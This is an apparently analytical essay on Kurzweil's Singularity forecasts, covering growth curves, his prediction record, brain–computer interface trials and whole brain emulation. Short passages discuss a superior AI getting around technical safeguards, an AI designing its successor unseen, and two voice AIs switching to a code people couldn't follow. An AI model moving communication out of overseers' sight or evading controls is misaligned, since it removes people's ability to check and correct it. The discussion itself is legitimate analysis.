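The economist John Quiggin (2005) wrote in *Singularity draft review*, his review of Kurzweil's book, that no exponential trend can continue indefinitely and that transistors would soon have to be smaller than atoms. Tyler Emerson, who defended the book in the comments, answered that the trend had already lasted a century across five kinds of machine, and that physics would in principle allow a one-kilogram computer to perform about 10^50 calculations per second. Another commenter replied that if the trend must end somewhere, anyone who says where is guessing. Emerson's figure shows that the laws of physics won't stop the growth soon, but engineering difficulties or costs could stop it much earlier.

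The physicist Theodore Modis thinks that the growth has already begun to slow. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, uses 28 milestones in the history of the universe, from the Big Bang to the Internet, which he had compiled from thirteen sources. Kurzweil used the same data in the 2005 book to show that change is accelerating. Modis assumes that all the milestones are equally important and that a milestone's importance is the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The added complexity is therefore

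complexity added = importance ÷ years until the next milestone,

so milestones that follow each other quickly count as large jumps in complexity.

He then fitted two curves to the results, an exponential and a logistic (the standard S-curve). The two are hard to tell apart early on. When a logistic has reached a tenth of its ceiling, the exponential that matched its beginning is only 11 per cent higher, but at the halfway point it is twice as high. Modis found that both curves fitted about equally well except at the latest data point, where the exponential was too high, and that the logistic was almost exactly at its halfway point in 1990. The exponential predicted five new milestones between 2009 and 2021, while the logistic predicted the next one in 2033 and the one after that in 2078. Modis counted none by 2021 and concluded that complexity is about to decline.

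Kurzweil's usual answer to S-curves is that a new method takes over when an old one levels off. That answer doesn't work here because Modis's milestones already include every such replacement, and the whole series still appears to bend.

Another problem with the test is that the exponential Modis rejects isn't the one Kurzweil uses. Modis fitted his curves to each milestone's number in the sequence instead of its date. On his exponential, the gaps between milestones shrink by about half each time, from six years to three to one and a half, so they add up to a finite time and infinitely many milestones would fall before about 2022. Kurzweil never predicted that, and he derived 2045 from the price of computing. Which events count as milestones is also a matter of opinion. Anyone who thinks the AI of the early 2020s is as important as the Internet already has a 29th milestone, about midway between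 the dates the exponential and the logistic give for it. Modis suggests that a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics and other fields could be the milestone of 2033.

### Whether cheap computing speeds up everything else

Quiggin doubted that the rest of the economy would accelerate even if the price of computing kept falling as Kurzweil expects. His copy of Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to arrive from the United States, as long as a steamship would have taken in his great-grandfather's time. Americans were spending more time in their cars than a generation earlier, and he thought nothing from recent biotechnology compared with penicillin or the Pill. One commenter objected that publishing contracts, not technology, had delayed the book, but Quiggin's general point doesn't depend on that example.

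He was interested in the argument from Moore's law. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, it rises a thousandfold in twenty. Computers might then do mostly the same things as before at almost no cost, and their contribution to economic growth would fade. Or digital methods might take over one activity after another, as they had already done in communications, where he put the rate of technical progress at 70 per cent a year after about 1990. A few years of growth like that across the whole economy would be extraordinary even without a Singularity.

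Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, the percentage by which people buy more when the price falls by one per cent. If the price falls a thousandfold and the elasticity is 1.5, people buy about 32,000 times as much, so total spending grows about 32-fold. If the elasticity is 0.5, they buy only about 32 times as much, and spending falls to about 1/32 of its earlier level. Spending stays level only if the elasticity is exactly one, which Quiggin called a knife-edge. He thought the true value was a bit greater than one. He was unconvinced that the Singularity was near, but he considered even a small chance of such rapid growth worth planning for.

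Quiggin republished the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, subtitled "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". In a new preface, he says the old review anticipated most current claims about AI and growth, but he doesn't explain the 20-year estimate. He posted it again in November with a more useful preface, in *The singularity and the knife-edge*. There he accepts that AI would take over the economy if superintelligent agents became real. The alternative is that AI transforms some fields, such as coding and mathematics, but leaves most others largely unaffected, so investors lose most of the money they have put into data centres. He found the second outcome "a bit more plausible" but said no one can tell for sure.

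This objection to the broad law weakens the forecast for 2045, because Kurzweil's merger needs medicine and very small robots to advance as quickly as computers have. It doesn't affect the date for AI, since a machine could match people at every intellectual task in 2029 even if transport and housing had barely changed.

### How his earlier predictions turned out

Kurzweil also made many shorter-range predictions, and people have scored them. The 1999 book describes life in 2009 and 2019 in detail. In 2010 he announced that he had made 108 predictions for 2009. John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, reported Kurzweil's own tally in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*: 89 entirely correct, 13 "essentially correct" because they would come true within a few years, 3 partly correct, 2 about ten years early and 1 wrong, which Kurzweil said had been a joke.

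Volunteers reached a very different result. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the 2009 material into 172 statements and asked two groups to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. In 2020 a further 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements on 105 statements about 2019. They rated 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 10 per cent undecided, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false (percentages are rounded). The table combines the strong and weak ratings.

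| Scored by | Target year | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Armstrong's nine direct volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Volunteers from the charity site Youtopia | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

Part of the difference comes from how people interpret his predictions. Kurzweil defended his prediction of displays in eyeglasses by pointing out that such displays existed and that he had never said they would be common. He also claimed that many if not most chips were already three-dimensional, but Rennie showed that three-dimensional chips were still a niche product. The score also depends on how the text is split into statements. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be conventional, and one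 assessor marked the first half false and the second half true. The second half is hardly a success, so counting it as one inflates his score.

These defences are generous, but a score of 30 or 40 per cent isn't terrible, because many of the statements were specific and a random guess at the details of life ten years ahead would nearly always be wrong. Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment.

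The 34 volunteers who rated the 2019 predictions agreed unanimously on five statements. They judged all five false, and all five were about virtual reality or three-dimensional images of distant people. Kurzweil had expected, for instance, that a convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available. His hardware predictions often failed too. Silicon remained the standard material for chips, and the nanotubes he expected were not needed to sustain the trend in computing power. In an early version of another forecast, on his own site, he predicted that computers would disappear into clothes and eyeglasses by 2009. By 2005 he was telling audiences that it would happen by 2010.

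He did better with software. A commenter on Armstrong's results noted in 2020 that speech recognition, live captions and translation apps had become good enough for everyday use only in the previous few years, and that few people in 1999 would have predicted this from the methods of the day. The two statements for 2019 that the volunteers rated most accurate were about society, specifically the persistence of an underclass and the struggle to protect privacy with encryption. Some other predictions came true for reasons he hadn't foreseen. Within months of the 2019 scoring date, a pandemic had moved most lessons and meetings online in many places.

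Readers of the 2019 scores proposed two ways to correct Kurzweil's dates. One is that he may be right about what will happen but ten years too early, which would move human-level AI from 2029 to 2039. The other is that everything may take twice as long as he says, which would double the thirty years from 1999 and give 2059. Both corrections may be too large for a forecast about software, where he has done best.

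### What the 2029 date looks like now

The forecast looks much less strange than it once did. According to Origo, when Kurzweil first named 2029, scientists thought human-level AI was at least a hundred years away. He has kept to the same year, which makes his forecast easier to test than Vinge's, with its changing conditions.

It is less clear what would count as success. Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor that a machine will pass as human by 2029. He has also said, as quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*, that an AI will by then "do everything that any human being can do". A program might imitate a person in conversation long before it can replace a plumber or run a laboratory. The 2001 essay explicitly sets the higher standard, since its description of human-level ability includes creativity, responding well to emotion and moving through the physical world.

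The evidence from late 2026 supports the 2029 date for some kinds of intellectual work. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a survey of the current debate, cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on how fast AI has improved at mathematics. He says that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that one has now solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. In the same debate, the writer Ramez Naam argues from OpenAI's data that AI can still automate only short parts of the research process. Both claims can be true if AI exceeds nearly everyone at some tasks but still needs people for others. A forecast that covers every task would be wrong if even a few still needed people in 2029.

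Progress so far provides very little evidence about the 2045 forecast. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, applied Kurzweil's definition of the Singularity as the moment when people merge with AI through brain–computer interfaces and become much smarter. He considered it obvious that this hasn't happened.

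### Merging with AI as a way to steer

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that progress will "literally get out of our control" and that our ability to pull the plug is an illusion. He is optimistic because he believes humans and machines won't be on separate sides. In an article defining the Singularity, he described people combining their knowledge, skills and personality quirks with the power of their computers. According to Origo, he now proposes that tiny robots travel through the bloodstream to the cortex and connect it to the cloud without surgery, though whether anyone can build such a connection is a separate question.

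If the merger works, the most intelligent beings on Earth will be descendants of people alive today and will keep human values because they are human. Kurzweil thought that most intelligence would eventually be nonbiological, but that it would derive from biological designs and belong to the same civilisation as humans. He expected the new minds to seem like "transcendent servants" to people who chose to stay unenhanced. Looking after those people would use only a trivial part of the minds' abilities.

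Kurzweil proposed separate safeguards for particular dangers. The computer scientist Bill Joy had argued in Wired that people should give up the most dangerous lines of research, but Kurzweil rejected this as a general policy. In the 2005 book he supported narrower bans, such as an agreement not to build machines that can reproduce in the natural environment, and fast defences against engineered viruses. His model was the fight against computer viruses, where defenders have mostly kept up with attackers.

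These safeguards are for biotechnology and nanotechnology. Kurzweil was much less reassuring about AI in the same book, writing that a greater intelligence would always find a way around technical measures designed by a lesser one. He relied instead on AI being closely integrated with society and on an open market, where each small step must be accepted before the next. That could work while products improve slowly and buyers can see what they are getting. It would work less well for a system that a company uses internally to design its successor, because customers would have no chance to reject it.

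Kurzweil's dates leave a 16-year gap between human-level AI in 2029 and the completed merger in 2045. He said that such a machine would "necessarily soar past" people, because it can copy its knowledge instantly and runs on much faster circuits. At one doubling a year, machines would have about 65,000 times as much computing power per dollar by 2045, while many people would still have ordinary brains or early implants. He might reply that the merger begins well before 2045 and that people and machines will improve together. But brain implants require surgery and medical trials, and an AI can improve without waiting for either.

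Even a finished merger might not preserve human values. If the artificial part of a mind has a million times the capacity of the biological part, it isn't clear why the biological part would stay in charge. Vinge also worried that an enhanced mind could outgrow its sympathy for the person it used to be. A brain link carries influence in both directions, so an AI with bad goals would gain access to the person connected to it. Its makers would need to know that its goals were good before anyone was connected.

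## Brain–computer interfaces as a way to extend the mind

Kurzweil's merger depends on the claim that, during the 2030s, implants or robots in the bloodstream will link the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles most reasoning and language, to outside computers, and so enlarge thought itself. A brain–computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. Such devices exist, and the best of them let paralysed people talk and hold jobs. Enlarging thought would require more than this. A phone can already fetch an answer its owner didn't know, so the link would have to let the outside computer take part in the thinking, as another region of the brain would.

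### From electrode to decoder

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a speech implant used by a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. It had left him paralysed and his speech very hard to understand. In 2023, when he was 45, surgeons placed four grids of 64 electrodes each in the part of his cortex that controls the muscles of speech. Wires run from the grids to a socket on his skull, and from there to computers on a cart.

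Each electrode picks up small voltages from the neurons around it. A neuron that fires produces a brief dip, and the software counts every dip deeper than 4.5 times the electrode's typical voltage. It also measures the power of the signal at the frequencies where these dips occur. That makes two numbers per electrode, or 512 in total, every 20 milliseconds. A neural network trained on his earlier sentences converts them into probabilities for the 39 basic sounds of American English. Language models then search for the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of 125,000. His brain signals drift from day to day, so the software keeps retraining itself while he uses it.

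He has to try to speak, and the decoder works out which sounds he was attempting, so the implant doesn't read his thoughts in any general sense. He first tried to speak aloud, at about 30 words per minute. Later he only mouthed the words, which took less effort, and his speed rose to more than 50. The language models also affect the output, because they rate plausible English as more likely than nonsense. Some nonsense still gets through, such as a sentence about getting "access to the premium waters for the anna doll", which he marked as wrong.

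### What the trials have achieved

The man used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present. He produced almost two million words at an average of 56 per minute and kept a full-time job. Before the implant, he managed 6.3 words per minute with a head-controlled mouse. He rated 53 per cent of his sentences exactly right, corrected another 13 per cent, and rated 26 per cent mostly right, which leaves about 8 per cent wrong. On sentences copied from a screen, word accuracy was above 99 per cent when he spoke aloud and 96.5 per cent when he mouthed the words. The data are unusually good because they cover nearly two years of ordinary life, but they come from one person.

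Speed has hardly improved in recent years. In 2023, *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* reported 62 words per minute for another patient with ALS, but the decoder got 23.8 per cent of the words wrong. Most of the progress since then seems to have been in accuracy and reliability, although comparing two patients is only a rough guide.

A different implant decodes attempted finger movements on an imagined keyboard. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports a top speed of 22 words per minute, with 1.6 per cent of words wrong. Calibration took as few as 30 sentences. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* gives the speed as 110 characters per minute, compared with 90 for an earlier implant that decoded imagined handwriting.

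Neuralink has the largest group of users mentioned here. Elon Musk founded it in 2016, according to Vance in *The Merge*. Its wireless implant sits in the skull, and a surgical robot inserts the flexible threads that carry the electrodes. Neuralink had 12 participants in September 2025 and 21 in January 2026, according to a Reuters report that Human Progress quotes. By November 2026 it had more than 30, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026).

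Some threads pulled back out of the first Neuralink patient's brain, and Musk said that only about 10 to 15 per cent of that patient's electrodes were working. About 400 electrodes worked in the second patient, or 39 per cent according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a French compilation of the company's announcements, reports that later changes improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 participants. Some participants have typed up to 40 words per minute by imagining finger movements, and Neuralink says the device has caused no serious adverse events. The company chose which results to publish, and the typing speed is a maximum, so that speed isn't directly comparable with an average over two years.

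Paradromics, a competitor, reports in *Think Fast* that its device transfers more than 200 bits per second on a benchmark the company created. The benchmark measures how much information the device can carry, not how fast a patient can communicate. The company also puts its device orders of magnitude ahead of Synchron's, which works from inside a blood vessel. Independent tests of both devices on the same task would be better evidence.

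### The speeds in bits per second

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. English is so predictable that a letter carries only about one bit. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, use this to estimate the output of a skilled typist, who types 120 words per minute, or ten characters per second, and so produces about ten bits per second. At five characters to a word, the conversion is

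bits per second = words per minute × 5 ÷ 60.

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Head-steered mouse, before the speech implant | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| Finger-movement implant, top speed | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink typing, top speed | 40 | 3.3 |
| Speech implant, average at home | 56 | 4.7 |
| Skilled typist | 120 | 10 |
| Natural conversation | 160 | 13 |

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a higher figure for speech, 39 bits per second across 17 languages. That estimate is higher mainly because it counts the information in each syllable and makes less allowance for how predictable whole sentences are. By that measure, the speech implant would reach about 14 bits per second. By either measure, it is about a third as fast as conversation.

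Researchers can measure cursor control directly, from how quickly and accurately someone selects targets on a screen. The man with the speech implant reached 2.9 bits per second. Neuralink says an able-bodied person with a mouse averages 8 to 10, and that one of its participants passed 10 in his first week. Card and colleagues found that the man with the speech implant did better on large targets with an ordinary eye tracker (2.6 bits per second) than with his implant (1.7), but the implant was much better for small ones.

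In 1993, Vinge wrote that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise only choose from menus. The speech implant shows that 5 bits per second can be enough for a job and a social life. Vinge also thought that a connection to the optic trunk, which carries signals from the eyes, might reach about a megabit per second, roughly 100,000 times the rate of the best cursor control.

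Vinge knew this would be hard, because engineers would need to understand the fine structure of the visual system and place an enormous web of electrodes very precisely. He thought that adding a fast channel to the brain would be far harder than taking over an existing one, and that simply inserting a grid of receivers wouldn't work. He suggested putting the grid into animal embryos so that the brain could develop around it, but that approach wouldn't help anyone already born.

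### The argument that people think at ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister think the brain itself is the bottleneck. They surveyed many kinds of behaviour and found that people make the choices that affect a task at a rate of about 10 bits per second, while their senses take in about a billion. One of their examples, reported in The Transmitter, is a teenager who solved a Rubik's Cube blindfolded in 12.78 seconds. A cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits, or only about 5 bits per second over the whole attempt.

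Meister told Scientific American that if Musk connected his brain to a computer, he would communicate with it no faster than by telephone. If Meister is right, better implants could make today's speech decoders roughly three times as fast, but not much faster than that.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the result "airtight" for conscious tasks but thought that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). That would matter for controlling a robotic body through an implant, but much less for enlarging thought, because the extra capacity is in the unconscious control of movement. *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, an article by Matt Angle on the Paradromics website, puts the bottleneck for cognitive tasks at less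 than 50 bits per second. That is a higher limit than Zheng and Meister's ten but still far below a megabit.

A more promising reply is that Zheng and Meister measured what people do, not how much is going on inside. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that a faster inner stream of plans or meanings could exist, and treats its size as an open question. But he gives a reason to doubt that it is orders of magnitude faster. Mammal brains grew several thousandfold in volume over evolution while their main rhythms kept nearly the same frequencies. One suggestion is that muscles set the pace, because a brain gains little from issuing commands faster than a body can carry them out. That explanation is speculative, and it wouldn't rule out modest gains.

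A low rate can also accomplish a lot. Ten bits can select one of 1,024 options, and each option could be a long and complicated task for a computer. A short sentence works the same way between two people who share a language and a history. So a person could direct a very capable AI at ten bits per second, but a healthy person can already do that by speaking.

### Reading an intention and adding a capacity to think

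Jiang distinguishes between how much neural activity a device records, how much of it software can decode, and how much the person can use or confirm. More electrodes directly increase only the amount recorded. Decoding improves with more data, but a user can't confirm a decision before making it.

A future decoder that didn't need the user to attempt any movement might pick up words the user was reading silently or had decided not to say. Only the user could reliably separate these from the intended message, and checking would take up some of the time that the faster decoder had saved. Jiang still expects real gains from software that predicts what a user wants and asks for fewer confirmations.

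Adding a capacity to think also requires sending information into the brain. Jiang argues that a skill can't be copied in like a file. If engineers recorded a pianist's brain activity and imposed it on a beginner, the pattern would have to fit the beginner's hands, muscles, hearing and habits of correcting mistakes. He thinks stimulation could speed up practice but not replace it. He leaves aside whether an implant could deliver factual knowledge, which is closer to what Kurzweil needs. If the facts arrived as language, the user would probably face the same limit as a reader. Xie and Alanwar put reading at 28 to 45 bits per second and report that comprehension suffers above that.

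The participants in the human trials described above were paralyzed or had lost their speech. The researchers measured how well they could communicate and control devices, so the results can't show that an implant improves a healthy person's memory or reasoning. Neuralink's fastest cursor user is the closest case to enhancement, but moving a cursor quickly isn't the same as thinking better. A fair test would have healthy people solve difficult problems with the same computer, some using an implant and others a keyboard. Without the keyboard group, researchers couldn't rule out that any improvement came entirely from the computer.

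### From electrodes to robots in the bloodstream

The speech implant has 256 electrodes and Neuralink's has about 1,000, while Kurzweil has written about billions of robots in the brain's blood vessels. Going from a thousand points of contact to a billion takes 20 doublings, which would have to happen about every five and a half months to get there by 2035.

Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) points out that engineers can't increase the number of connections just by adding more threads, because each one displaces brain tissue. The patent, issued in November 2026, instead describes growing neurons outside the body and laying them on the surface of the cortex, where they would extend connections into the brain. A camera or electrodes would read the new neurons, and light would send signals to them. This could produce far more connections than surgeons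 could place by hand, but a patent doesn't show that a device works.

Robots in the bloodstream would avoid displacing tissue, since the brain already has a dense network of capillaries. But each robot would have to fit through the narrowest capillaries without causing a clot, stay near the right neurons, detect or influence them from inside the vessel, and exchange data with a receiver outside the skull. The robots would also have to use very little power. A billion robots using one millionth of a watt each would release 1,000 watts of heat inside an organ that normally runs on about 20. To keep the total to one watt, each robot could use only a billionth of a watt. The human trials above don't test any of these abilities, so success with electrodes is weak evidence that such robots will arrive in the 2030s.

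### How long surgery, trials and approval take

In May 2023, seven years after its founding, Neuralink received permission to test its device in people, and it implanted the first one in January 2024. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, a study meant to show that a device is safe and effective enough to sell. A Romanian report, Cotidianul's *Elon Musk a primit undă verde pentru implantul de cip în creier*, notes that the company hasn't said how many people will take part or when the trial will end. A news summary, AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026), says that researchers will follow participants for 24 months after surgery. If recruitment takes a year, the last follow-up would be in late 2029. Approval only for people with ALS might then come around 2030, or sooner if the regulator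 accepts earlier results.

Healthy people would have to wait longer. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, from 2024, Musk said the company could consider them once thousands of people had used the device for years with minimal risk. If the number of users doubled every year from 30, it would reach about 2,000 at the end of 2032, and the years of safe use would come after that. But Musk expected some patients to communicate faster than healthy people well before then. A robot for the bloodstream would be a new device, so its makers would have to start safety testing from scratch.

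Musk's schedules have been too optimistic. In the same interview he hoped for ten participants by the end of 2024, but Neuralink reached three. On the last day of 2025 he announced high-volume production and almost entirely automated surgery for 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk*. Eleven months later, the company still reported between 30 and 39 participants.

### Keeping up with AI

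Musk's long-term reason for building implants is that people communicate too slowly to work with advanced AI. He said that if an AI can communicate at terabits per second while you communicate at bits per second, it's "like talking to a tree", and even a friendly AI would get bored waiting. He thought implants might reach a megabit per second within five years, or by about 2029. Starting from ten bits per second in late 2026, meeting that date would take almost 17 doublings, or about one every two months.

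Even at a megabit per second, the person would communicate a million times more slowly than the AI in Musk's example. A faster connection would send thoughts more quickly but wouldn't speed up thinking. Musk thought people with faster links would probably become wordier, and he acknowledged that compressing an idea into a few words may improve it. Machines need not communicate with each other at human speeds. Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice programs talking in English confirmed that they were both AIs, then switched to modem-like sounds that people couldn't understand. Having people check every exchange would slow such programs down, even if those people had implants.

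Musk also suggested that people could remain useful as a source of will. He described the cortex as much smarter than the limbic system, the older part of the brain involved in drives and emotions, yet mostly working to satisfy it. If things go well, he said, AI might also try to make the limbic system happy. But the cortex and the limbic system evolved together and share one body, so neither can go on without the other. An AI on a distant server doesn't depend on any particular person in that way. It would serve people only if its makers had given it that goal, and then ten bits per second would be enough for people to tell it what they wanted.

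## Copying a human brain into a computer

Whole brain emulation would put a person's whole mind into a computer, whereas a brain implant leaves its user thinking with a biological brain, at that brain's speed. On good enough hardware, an emulation could run faster than real time, which would make it a weak superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. People could also make back-up copies of an emulation, so the mind could survive the death of the body.

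The best-known plan is *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 Oxford workshop. The roadmap treats emulating a brain as an engineering problem with a clear goal, and estimates what the work would require and how soon computers would be powerful enough.

### Scan, translate, simulate

The first step is to scan a brain. Technicians would preserve it with chemicals, cut it into extremely thin slices and image each slice finely enough to show the synapses, the connections between neurons. Participants in the workshop that led to *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* thought this would take a resolution of about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Scanning this way destroys the brain, but the roadmap says scanning a living one would be much harder.

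The second step translates the images into a model. Software follows each neuron from slice to slice, finds its synapses, identifies its cell type and estimates how strongly it affects its neighbours. In the third step, a computer runs the model and connects it to a simulated body in a simulated environment. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the body and environment would need only a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to simulate the brain.

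In principle, researchers could copy a brain without knowing how it produces thought. They would need a complete list of its parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, and the behaviour should follow from these. Cannon used the same idea in his reply to Allen. But researchers would still have to know which details matter, and the plan assumes that details below some level can be left out.

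Brain emulation assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom called scale separation, meaning that details below some level can be ignored. You can emulate an old computer without simulating the electrons in its chips, because small changes in the current don't change the ones and zeros. In turbulent water, though, tiny eddies affect large ones, so no level can be ignored. If the brain is like turbulent water in this respect, emulation is infeasible.

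### The levels of detail and their dates

The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from high-level descriptions of thinking down to quantum physics. The table shows five of them and, for each, the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough processing power to emulate a human brain in real time.

| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Ordinary computers | Supercomputers |
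|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Each neuron's firing and its connections | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Also voltages, currents and ion channels within each neuron | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 |
| 8 | Also proteins and the states of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2100 | 2052 |
| 10 | Every molecule | 10^43 | 2201 | 2111 |

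In an informal poll, most workshop participants thought that levels 4 to 6 would be enough. The date depends heavily on which level is needed. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that computing power per dollar grew tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers. Level 5 needs 10,000 times as much computing power as level 4, so that power would arrive 26 years later on the slower trend and about 14 years later on the faster one.

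"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" concludes that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if simulating the electrical activity of neurons (level 5) is detailed enough. If computing power per dollar grows at the slower projected rate, meeting that date would require far more than $1 million of hardware. A project that spent $1 billion could start in 2049, while one that spent $1 million would have to wait until 2068.

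The supercomputer dates look too early for the stated budget of $1 million. They match a calculation that starts from Roadrunner, the fastest machine of 2008, at 1.7 × 10^15 operations per second, but the roadmap prices such a machine at about $100 million. A hundredfold drop in price would take about seven more years, which moves level 5 from 2033 to 2040.

All of these dates are for hardware. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom expected the likeliest obstacles to be computing power and money for large scanning facilities, and they saw nothing to stop anyone from attempting to emulate an invertebrate. Their expectation about the obstacles has not held up well. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found that large clusters of graphics chips had already run highly simplified simulations approaching the size of a human brain. For large brains, memory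 and the connections between chips now limit the hardware more than processing speed does, and the models' main limitation is a lack of biological data.

### From the worm to a speck of human cortex

Biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986. In 2024 they completed a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. Researchers have imaged the whole brain of a larval zebrafish several times, but they are still checking the reconstructions.

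Copying a mammal's brain is much further off. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the whole. It contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest reconstructed human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of a brain. People have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

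Software makes mistakes when it traces neurons, and having people correct them is expensive. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million. Human proofreading would add $7–21 billion, or $100–300 for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer AI methods can make proofreading cost about as much as imaging, at least for cubic-millimetre samples. If this also works for a whole brain, the total for a mouse would fall to several hundred million dollars.

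### Why a wiring diagram is not an emulation

Nobody has produced a faithful digital version of the worm *C. elegans*, forty years after scientists mapped its nervous system. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, calls this a standard argument of sceptics, who also cite the Blue Brain Project, a rodent brain simulation begun in 2005. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes recent simulations of the worm as imperfect and limited to a few of its behaviours.

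A map of a brain's connections leaves out most of what determines how the connected cells behave. Electron microscopes reveal little about the types of receptors at a synapse, which affect how strongly a signal passes, or the types of ion channels in a neuron, which affect how easily it fires. The map also omits hormones and other chemicals that change how whole circuits work.

Recording a living brain could supply some of this information, but no one has recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once. The best figures are about 80 per cent for larval zebrafish, 50 per cent for the worm and 1 per cent for the mouse, usually at speeds too slow to detect single spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording to keep lagging behind mapping in large brains, because only dead tissue can be kept under a microscope for years. To emulate a human brain, researchers would therefore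 need a reliable way to infer what a neuron does from its structure and molecules, and they would first have to learn how to do this from small animals.

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (October 2026), Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues tested how much a map can do by itself. They turned a map of a fly's brain and nerve cord into a network of 172,433 simple model neurons, using neuron settings from an earlier model and no training. They then connected the network to a simulated body that had to walk around walls to find the sources of smells.

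The simulated fly reached 95 per cent of the sources. It reached 18 per cent when the researchers shuffled the wiring but kept each neuron's number and type of connections, and a random walk at the same speed reached about 7 per cent. The specific wiring pattern therefore matters a great deal for this task. But the team wrote the rules that turned smells into nerve signals and nerve signals into steps, so the network steered the fly without working out how to move each leg.

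The team tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, and seven met criteria written down in advance. The escape pathway failed at its last link, which in a real fly is partly an electrical connection. The map lacked that connection, so the researchers had to add it by hand. A smell activated 68 per cent of the cells that encode odours, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a living fly, until the researchers reduced the output of one class of neuron to 15 per cent of its original strength. Software that predicts each neuron's transmitter from the images also mislabelled an inhibitory neuron as excitatory.

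### The claim that a company had uploaded a fly

Seven months earlier, Andregg (2026), the head of a start-up called Eon Systems, had made a much bolder claim for a similar kind of model. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, he announced that his company had used a map of the fly's brain to control a simulated body with "91% behavior accuracy". Barrientos, in *Scientists Upload Complete Fruit Fly Brain to Digital Body*, called this the first emulation of an entire brain, including all 139,255 neurons.

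Specialists objected quickly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that Eon had combined existing models, and asks how the brain could control the body when the simulation seemed to lack the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, an Eon adviser and president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, said he had warned the company not to claim a fly upload without very good evidence. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, asked for agreed definitions and tests.

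Part of the disagreement is about what "emulation" means. Sandberg and Bostrom reserved the word for a model that reproduces the causes inside the brain as well as the behaviour, and Zanichelli and colleagues use it the same way. Their counterexample is a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer very well but, if you asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, would probably make one up.

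Uploading also usually means copying an individual, memories included, and a person who hoped to survive as an upload would want the copy to remember their life. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested testing whether memories carry over by training an animal before scanning it and checking whether the emulation still shows the trained response. The fly in the October experiment did learn to avoid a smell, but it learned this inside the simulation, so the experiment didn't test whether a memory can be copied.

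### A deliberately naive extrapolation

Suppose that the number of neurons in the largest mapped brain grows exponentially, as Kurzweil says computing power does. The worm and the fly give a growth rate, and a human brain has 86 billion neurons, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*:

doublings from worm to fly = log₂(139,255 ÷ 302) ≈ 8.8

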